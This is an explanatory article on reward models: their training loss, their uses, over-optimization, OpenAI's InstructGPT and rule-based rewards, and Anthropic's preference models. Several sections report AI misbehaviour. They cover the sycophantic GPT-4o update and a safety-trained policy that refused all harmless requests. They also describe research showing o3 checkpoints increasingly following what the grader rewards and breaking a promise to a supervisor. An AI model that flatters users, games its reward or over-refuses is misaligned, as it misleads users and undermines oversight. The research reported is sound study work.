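# Published reward models from industry and open-source groups: their base models, training data and uses

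## What a reward model is and what it is used for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a judgement of the response's quality, usually as one number. Developers build reward models from language models, train them mostly on choices between two answers, and use their scores to train or steer other language models. Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model, called the policy, writes answers and is trained to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022.

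### Why laboratories train a scorer

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but no program can compute whether an explanation is clear or a summary fair. People can judge these qualities, but not as fast as a training run produces attempts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They collected a limited number of human judgements, trained a network to predict them, and used its predictions as the reward. Their tasks were Atari games and simulated robots, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

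The people in that experiment compared two short clips instead of grading each one. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. Labellers can compare two items without all having to apply a grading scale in the same way. Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to large language models. Labellers read a Reddit post and two summaries of it, then picked the better summary. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons, and even this easier form of labelling took thousands of hours.

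### From language model to scorer

A reward model starts as a language model, here called the base model, which has often already been trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to that point. Its last layer turns the hidden state into one value for every token in the vocabulary, and these values give the probabilities of the next token.

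To make a reward model, developers replace that last layer with a linear layer that has a single output, a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state. They feed in the prompt followed by the response and read the score $r$ at the final token, where the hidden state can draw on the whole text. Stiennon and colleagues gave the new layer random starting weights. The rest of the network keeps what it has already learned about language, so training only has to teach it which answers people like.

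The training data consists of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The network scores both, and training reduces this loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, hence the name Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, starts the derivation by giving each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i$, so that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$ turns this probability into $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the labeller's choice.

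Suppose a reward model gives two answers scores of 1.5 and 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the labeller prefers the second answer, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. A model that gives both answers in every pair the same score has a loss of 0.69, which is the baseline to improve on. If 73 labellers in 100 would pick the first answer, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1, so in principle the difference between two scores reflects the share of labellers who would prefer each answer.

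Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same probability and the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change any predictions. A score of 3 from one reward model therefore cannot be compared with a score of 3 from another. Comparing scores across prompts within a single model also requires caution, because the answers in each training pair share a prompt, and any amount the model adds to the scores of all answers to that prompt cancels out of the loss. Developers often set the zero point by hand after training. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

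Where labellers have rated each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, developers can also train the same single-output network by regression, minimising the squared difference between score and rating. The scores then have a fixed scale, but they depend on how consistently people use it. Another design, the generative reward model, keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes its judgement as text, often with reasoning first and a score or verdict at the end. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also counts as generative those systems that skip the written critique and take the score from the probability of a particular answer token. Since 2025, developers of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi have used written judgements for part of their models' training.

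### Five uses of the score

In RLHF proper, the score is the reward. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the finished text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in most early work proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights in small steps. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a deduction that grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues used the total

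$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy's probability of writing it, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ the starting model's probability, and $\beta$ a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. Take an answer with a score of 1.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.05, and suppose the policy has become about 22,000 times likelier than the starting model to write exactly that text. The logarithm is 10, the penalty 0.5, and the total reward 1.0. (Ratios of that size are unremarkable, because the probability of an answer is a product over all its tokens.) The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. It also keeps the policy's answers close to those on which the reward model was trained, where its scores deserve the most trust.

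Best-of-$n$ sampling doesn't change the language model's weights. The language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The method is simple, but each reply takes $n$ times as much computation to generate.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers sample several answers per prompt, keep those the reward model scores highest, and fine-tune the policy to imitate them, with the same loss as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The extra computation for sampling and scoring is needed only during training, not each time the model is used.

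Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but a reward model can still help create the pairs. A common method is to sample several answers from the policy, score them with a reward model, and pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

Finally, developers use reward models to score training examples and discard the worst, or to compare versions of a model saved during training and keep the one whose answers score best. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the second method to choose their supervised model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper.

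These uses depend on the reward model's accuracy to very different degrees. A filter that discards the lowest-scoring tenth of a dataset can tolerate considerable error. PPO trains a policy against the reward model for thousands of steps, so the policy can learn to produce outputs that the reward model systematically scores too high.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Developers usually report how often a reward model ranks a pair of outputs the way the labellers did, on pairs held out from training. Guessing gives 50%. On summaries of news articles, the larger reward model from Stiennon and colleagues, with 6.7 billion parameters, matched the labellers' choice 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers matched each other (66.9%). Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the labellers for InstructGPT. Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. In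 *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, they agreed on 70% of pairs when judging helpfulness and 86% when judging harmlessness.

Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate a reward model can be, but the agreement rate alone does not determine that limit. If 84% of labellers favour the same answer on every pair, two labellers picked at random agree about 73% of the time, and a model that always sides with the majority matches a random labeller 84% of the time. If labellers are instead unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 73% of the time, but no model can exceed 73% accuracy. An accuracy in the low seventies may therefore be close to the best possible or about ten points below it. Accuracies on different test sets are not comparable, because some test sets keep every label, some keep only pairs on which people agreed, and some take their labels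 from another model.

Much of the disagreement also comes from differences of taste rather than error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets and found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples of these pairs that they read, differences over how long an answer should be played a part in 38% of cases for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2, while factual or other errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. In theory, the Bradley-Terry loss should lead reward models to give such answers nearly equal scores, but in the models they tested, the score gaps on these pairs were much like those on pairs where everyone agreed. Training a policy on such scores pushes it firmly towards one side even when the disagreement is a matter of taste.

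Another reason not to rely too heavily on accuracy is that the most accurate reward model may not be the best one to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives fairly direct evidence of this. It compares two kinds of generative reward model trained to judge short stories, one that reasons in writing before its verdict and one that gives only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to a larger reference judge. The two kinds were also trained differently, and the reference judge is itself a learned model, so the result does not show whether written reasoning itself makes a judge worse to train against.

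### Over-optimization

A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, and training a policy against it exploits its errors. Over-optimization means continuing to raise the reward model's score after people stop judging the answers to be better. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with increasing optimization against an early reward model, and had people compare the resulting summaries with the references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, people liked them less while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. The team's later reward models also had a weakness that a policy could exploit. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6%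 of the time.

Human labels are too expensive for mapping the effect in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the labeller, smaller proxy models learned from its choices, and the experimenters optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and its starting point, two curves fitted the gold score well:

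$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ (unrelated to the KL coefficient above) sets how fast that gain shrinks. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and past twice that distance the answers are worse than the original model's. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not raise the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

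Random error alone would not produce the fall in the true score. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would still raise the true score, though by less than the proxy score rose. For the true score to fall, the reward model's errors must become larger or more systematic as the policy produces text unlike the reward model's training data.

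Collecting more labels raises the achievable gain from reward optimization, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive that this gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, and their experiments fit the formula closely. On the simplest reading of the formula, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by about 12%. DPO is also subject to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to DPO-type methods as well.

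This problem affected a widely used product in April 2025, when OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o that made the model endorse nearly anything a user said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on RLHF, the training metrics had looked healthy, but one reward signal had overpowered the primary rewards, and neither offline benchmarks nor user trials caught the problem.

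### Released, or only described

A laboratory may mean several things by "publishing" a reward model. If it releases the weights, anyone can run the model, test it for biases and train other models against it, but they cannot tell from the weights alone whose preferences it was trained on. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, could use a 70-billion-parameter reward model from NVIDIA as their gold labeller because NVIDIA had released the weights.

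If the preference data is released, outsiders can inspect the labels and train a different reward model on them. How much they can learn depends on the form of the data. The original HelpSteer2 release combined ratings across annotators and left out samples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues could study the disagreements only because the dataset's creators supplied the individual labels. The labelling instructions are separate from the data, and without them it is hard to tell whether annotators rewarded long answers because they preferred them or because they were told to. The licence determines who may use the released material and whether they may use it commercially.

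If a developer describes a reward model in a paper but does not release it, readers know only what the developer reported about its size, training data and accuracy. They cannot run the model to score new answers.

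## OpenAI's InstructGPT reward model

The 2022 reward model behind InstructGPT has 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank answers to some 33,000 prompts, trained the model on those rankings, and then used it to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI has since moved to combining several reward signals in one training run, and it has disclosed much less about them. The 2022 design shaped much of what other developers built. Meta, for example, reused its loss function.

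### The summarization model that came before

OpenAI had developed most of the method two years earlier, on summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues built reward models from language models that they had already fine-tuned to imitate the summaries people wrote of their own posts. In an earlier project, labellers had given high ratings to summaries that researchers thought were fairly poor, so this time the researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

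The results supported using a learned reward. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained against the reward model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which explained some of the advantage, but most of it remained after the researchers corrected for length.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that doubling the number of training comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Despite the gain from size, OpenAI did not build the largest reward model it could for its next project.

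### Prompts and rankings

InstructGPT had to handle whatever customers typed, so Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers. Of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, 26,584 came from people trying out earlier InstructGPT models in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models, and labellers wrote the other 6,623. Almost half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement, and about 96% were in English. The customers were also unrepresentative of the public, because for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees.

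OpenAI hired the labellers through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate requests. OpenAI chose those who did well and whose judgements matched its researchers'. Nineteen of those hired later answered a voluntary survey. Three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each), then American (17%).

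For each prompt, a labeller rated between four and nine responses from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. Most of the responses came from supervised models and some from policies trained with PPO. Ranking is an efficient way to collect preferences because a ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The full set therefore held between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties, which OpenAI dropped. To limit costs, OpenAI had most pairs judged by only one contractor each.

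### Training on a whole ranking at once

The pairs from one ranking are far from independent. In a ranking of nine, each answer appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate example, the network could update on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data, and it overfitted: it learned the particular answers in the training set at the expense of new ones. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one batch element, with the loss

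$$\text{loss per prompt} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} -\log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here $r_1$ to $r_K$ are the scores of the prompt's $K$ responses, ordered from the labeller's most to least preferred, and the sum runs over every pair. This is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over a ranking, so a prompt with nine responses counts no more than a prompt with four. For a prompt with nine responses, training scores each response once, takes all 36 differences, and makes one update. This saves a great deal of computation and also improved accuracy on held-out data.

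Each update used 64 prompts, and so at most 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. OpenAI trained the model for one epoch (a single pass through the data), or about 520 updates. Further passes quickly made the model worse on held-out comparisons, but changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

Ouyang and colleagues give two accounts of the base model. In the main text, they start from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model with its output layer removed. In the appendix, the final reward model starts from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fine-tuned on nine public language datasets, mostly tests of reading comprehension and reasoning. The appendix is more specific and is probably the better guide to the final model. The team attributes the choice mostly to "historical reasons" and got similar results from plain GPT-3 and the SFT model, so the discrepancy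 matters more for reproducing the model than for interpreting its results.

OpenAI also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters. These could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable, and PPO would have needed far more computation with them. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter models trained reliably and produced equally good policies. Anthropic, working on the same problem at the time, used larger preference models.

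### Whose preferences the scores predict

A reward model trained on 40 people's choices might learn only those people's habits. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. They used three random seeds. The models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the left-out group 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

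A drop of under three points suggests that the model had mostly learned preferences the labellers shared. But all five groups had passed the same screening, read the same instructions and asked the same researchers their questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about people outside that pool. OpenAI also hired separate labellers who had not gone through the screening, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. However, they came from the same vendors, and matching an overall preference between finished policies is a much easier test than predicting individual choices.

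The labellers worked partly from shared instructions. While they were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. People therefore judged the resulting policies by different priorities from those used to train the reward model. The InstructGPT paper excerpts the final evaluation instructions, which give the reverse of the order behind the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm, which is what one would expect from labels that put helpfulness first.

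InstructGPT tended to hedge, giving several possible answers to questions that had one clear answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* suggests that the reward model may have learned to score hedging highly because the labellers' instructions encouraged them to reward humility about what is known.

### Reward, value function and checkpoint selection

The main use of the score was as the reward in PPO. The final InstructGPT models maximised this objective:

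$$E_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(x)\right]$$

The first bracket is the reward model's score $r_\theta(x,y)$ minus the KL penalty, with $\beta = 0.02$. Before PPO began, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero. The last term, which was new, rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, and $\gamma = 27.8$ sets its weight. OpenAI added it because PPO on its own had made the policy worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the lost abilities.

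PPO also needs a value function, a second network that estimates from an unfinished answer what reward the policy can expect. PPO then makes a token more likely if the result is better than the estimate, and less likely if it is worse. OpenAI initialized this network with the reward model's weights, as it had in the summarization project. Both networks output a single number for a text, so the value function can already distinguish good answers from bad ones fairly well when training starts. This is why the instability of the 175-billion-parameter reward models was a major reason not to use them.

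OpenAI also used the reward model outside PPO, as a cheap substitute for human raters. The supervised models' loss on held-out data stopped improving after one epoch, but their reward model scores and human ratings kept rising, so OpenAI trained them for 16 epochs and selected checkpoints by reward model score. The policies that went into PPO came from a separate, two-epoch run. OpenAI also used the score to choose the introductory text for GPT-3's prompts, in a contest between two researchers who had each spent an hour looking for the best one.

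Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to the supervised model 73.4% of the time. The second comparison is better evidence of the reward model's effect, because both models had learned from human-written demonstrations and only InstructGPT had gone through PPO.

OpenAI never released the reward model's weights or the rankings used to train it. It did publish its labelling instructions and samples of its models' outputs on public datasets. This was less open than its earlier summarization project, where anyone could download the comparisons and train a reward model on them.

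### Rule-based rewards

InstructGPT's reward model learned what labellers wanted only from their choices, an approach OpenAI found unreliable for safety. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that was trained with human safety labels and refused every harmless request in their evaluation. The annotators had produced too few examples of bad refusals, so the reward model never learned that refusing could be wrong. In another experiment, some annotators judging answers to self-harm requests favoured those that gave a US hotline number, which is of no use to people elsewhere.

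The alternative was to write the rules down and have a language model check them. Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's policy into yes-or-no propositions about an answer, such as whether it contains a short apology, judges the user, or complies with the request. A grader, itself a language model, reads the prompt and answer and gives a probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true. The system then adds a weighted sum of these features to the score of an ordinary reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human judgements of helpfulness alone:

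$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $p$ is the prompt and $c$ the answer. To find the weights $w_i$, the researchers had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. They then minimised $\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better}))$ over the pairs. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to an answer with dangerous instructions and 1.5 to a good refusal. The loss starts at 1.5, and it reaches zero once the rules add at least 1.5 more to the refusal than to the dangerous answer. There are only about two dozen weights for each type of request, and a laptop can fit them in minutes. People labelled just 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

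Mu and colleagues compared three policies. The first three columns below come from team members who judged answers without knowing which model wrote them. The last column comes from an automated check on harmful requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Reward used in PPO | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 | WildChat answers without disallowed content |
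|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

F1 combines the first two columns. The rules score highest on it, but they lead the helpfulness-only policy by 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, and the helpfulness-only policy also scores higher than the one with human safety labels. The WildChat column is better evidence for the rules. The rules mainly help by stopping most harmful answers without the refusals that came with the human labels, although they let through somewhat more disallowed content. The method also depends on a capable grader. The largest grader judged 93.6% of the propositions correctly, and the smallest 43.8%.

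OpenAI released code and example data for its rule-based rewards, but not the helpfulness model they were added to. According to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI had used these rewards since the launch of GPT-4, alongside human feedback for qualities that are hard to state as rules, such as how good an essay is.

### A mixture of signals, and what went wrong with GPT-4o

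By 2025, the reward for ChatGPT's models combined several weighted signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains the overly agreeable GPT-4o update of that April, the signals address whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not describe the primary signal or give any of the weights. The thumbs data is therefore the best-documented suspected cause, but OpenAI did not present it as the only one.

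Thumbs-up data could favour flattery because users are judging answers to their own messages and may well enjoy being agreed with. InstructGPT's labellers instead judged answers to other people's prompts, with instructions on what to look for. Ryan Lowe, who co-led the InstructGPT team and later left OpenAI, called any use of thumbs-up data risky. "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong," he wrote in a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*.

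Before launch, OpenAI tested the update on a small share of users and looked at measures that included their thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so it was partly checking the model against the same signal it had trained on. Those results were good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and launched the update. Afterwards it said it would treat personality and behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

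### The goblins

A more harmless case shows in greater detail how a small bias in a reward can spread. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that made ChatGPT playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of the word, nearly 80 times as many per response as other answers.

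To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, and creature metaphors were evidently an easy but unintended way to get a high score.

The habit spread to answers written without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion as in answers written with them. OpenAI also found many examples in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which a policy learns a habit from a reward, developers train the next model on the policy's answers, and that model starts out with the habit. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by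 then, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress mentions of goblins.

The error is worrying for anyone training a policy because it looked so ordinary. A labeller would not see one creature metaphor in one answer as a mistake, and nobody could have found the problem from an accuracy figure for the reward. It became visible only after training had made the metaphors more frequent. OpenAI has not said whether the Nerdy reward came from a model trained on preferences, like InstructGPT's, or from a language model following written criteria.

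### Rewarding traits, and policies that track the grader

OpenAI has also tried to use this kind of spread to improve models' behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. On 44 of 53 evaluations, including tests of deception and of exploiting flaws in a reward, the resulting model did better than one trained with the same amount of computation. Training on health conversations alone also improved behaviour in unrelated areas.

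A policy may also behave well on such tests because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite style; in the other, the preferences are swapped. If both copies write in the same style, their beliefs about the grader make no difference. The more each copy follows the style it was taught that graders reward, the more their code differs.

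Højmark and colleagues applied the test to successive checkpoints from a training run of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, before any safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to widen as reinforcement learning continued, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. The method also gave sensible results on an open model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to exploit its rewards. The gap on one coding feature was 86 points for that model, against 33 for the unmodified version.

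The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Whether the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task made little difference for the early checkpoint but a large difference for the late one.

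## Anthropic's preference models

In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic trained reward models, which it calls preference models, for a general-purpose assistant. The largest had 52 billion parameters, compared with 6 billion for the reward model OpenAI built for InstructGPT in the same period. Anthropic first trained its models on millions of public votes and edits, then on its own labels, which it later published. OpenAI did not publish its labels for InstructGPT. Anthropic has said much less about how it scores answers when training current Claude models.

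### Training on upvotes first

Human comparisons are expensive, so Anthropic wanted each one to teach the network as much as possible. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, added a stage that they called preference model pretraining. It comes after ordinary language model training and before training on human feedback, and it uses judgements that people have already left on the internet:

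- Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied 5.8 million pairs of answers. An answer's score was $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded, plus 1 if the person who asked had accepted it. An answer with seven upvotes therefore scored 3, or 4 if accepted.
- Reddit supplied 1.1 million pairs of comment threads that differed only in the last comment. The one with more upvotes counted as better.
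- Wikipedia supplied 1.4 million pairs from edits that undid suspected vandalism. The restored text counted as better than the vandalised text.

None of this data shows how an assistant should behave, but it contains over eight million pairs, while a typical set of human comparisons has thousands or tens of thousands. Anthropic used these pairs to teach the network what good answers have in common, then used the scarce task-specific labels to adapt it to the task. With only 500 task-specific pairs, this method clearly raised the accuracy of models above about a billion parameters, but not of smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller.

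Askell and colleagues first pretrained the network to rank answer A above answer B. They got better results by training it to score A higher with the label "good" than with the label "bad", and B higher with "bad" than with "good". Accuracy after fine-tuning was about 5 points higher with 500 pairs and 2 points higher with 5,000. They suggest that a network trained on rankings learns a detailed order of merit, which fine-tuning must partly undo if the new task orders things differently. They checked this with 676 meaningless symbols in an arbitrary order. The more the order in pretraining differed from the final order, the less pretraining helped, and a badly scrambled order was worse than no pretraining.

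Pretraining on the preference loss alone often gave worse results than skipping this stage. Adding the ordinary language modelling loss, which trains the network to predict the better text of each pair, fixed this. Askell and colleagues suspect that the preference loss alone teaches superficial cues, such as length, that don't carry over to other tasks.

### Conversations with crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the preference models that Anthropic used for RLHF. They come in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times the size of the one before. All went through the pretraining stage and then a single epoch on human comparisons, with the same Bradley-Terry loss that OpenAI used.

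InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to prompts that mostly came from customers. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts themselves, in conversation with a model. At each turn they saw two replies, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. In the helpfulness task they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other task, red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the *more harmful* reply. Training then treated the other reply as the better one. Anthropic kept the two sets of comparisons separate and collected them in three tranches:

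| Tranche | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial 52-billion-parameter model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-n sampling, usually with 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Policies trained with RLHF, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

The model that wrote the first tranche's replies had been trained to behave as if it had just read 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. For the second tranche, a preference model trained on the first tranche selected which replies to show. The third tranche came from policies trained against later preference models, so the replies workers compared kept improving.

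Most of the data came from US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and the rest from freelancers on Upwork. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic judged workers by the quality and variety of their writing, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations are also good judges of replies. Unlike OpenAI before it, Anthropic didn't screen workers for agreement with its own researchers.

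Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and hoped that variety would make up for the lack of checking. They gave firmer guidance on honesty, telling workers that lying isn't helpful and that the model often made up websites and statistics. Even so, workers often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have checked with a single click.

When Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the test comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% agreement between OpenAI's researchers and labellers on summary comparisons. Part of the gap may come from the task, since two replies in an open-ended conversation can be good in different ways. The sample may also have been unusually hard, because the preference model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set. The largest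 preference model's choices matched the researchers' slightly more often than the crowdworkers' did. This can happen because training on many people's choices averages out some of their individual quirks and mistakes.

### Accuracy and calibration

On helpfulness data, accuracy rose steadily with both model size and the amount of data. The formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their results gives an accuracy of about 72% for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons. If the formula uses natural logarithms, doubling the data adds about one percentage point and doubling the model size adds about half a point. OpenAI had found a similar gain from data in its summarization work, but a much larger one from model size.

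Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the replies. The final preference model, trained on all the data, matched workers' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base tranche, 70% from the rejection-sampling tranche and 67% from the online tranche. Accuracy fell because the replies got better, and good replies are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. This is a problem for RLHF, which trains the policy to produce the kind of replies that the preference model ranks least accurately.

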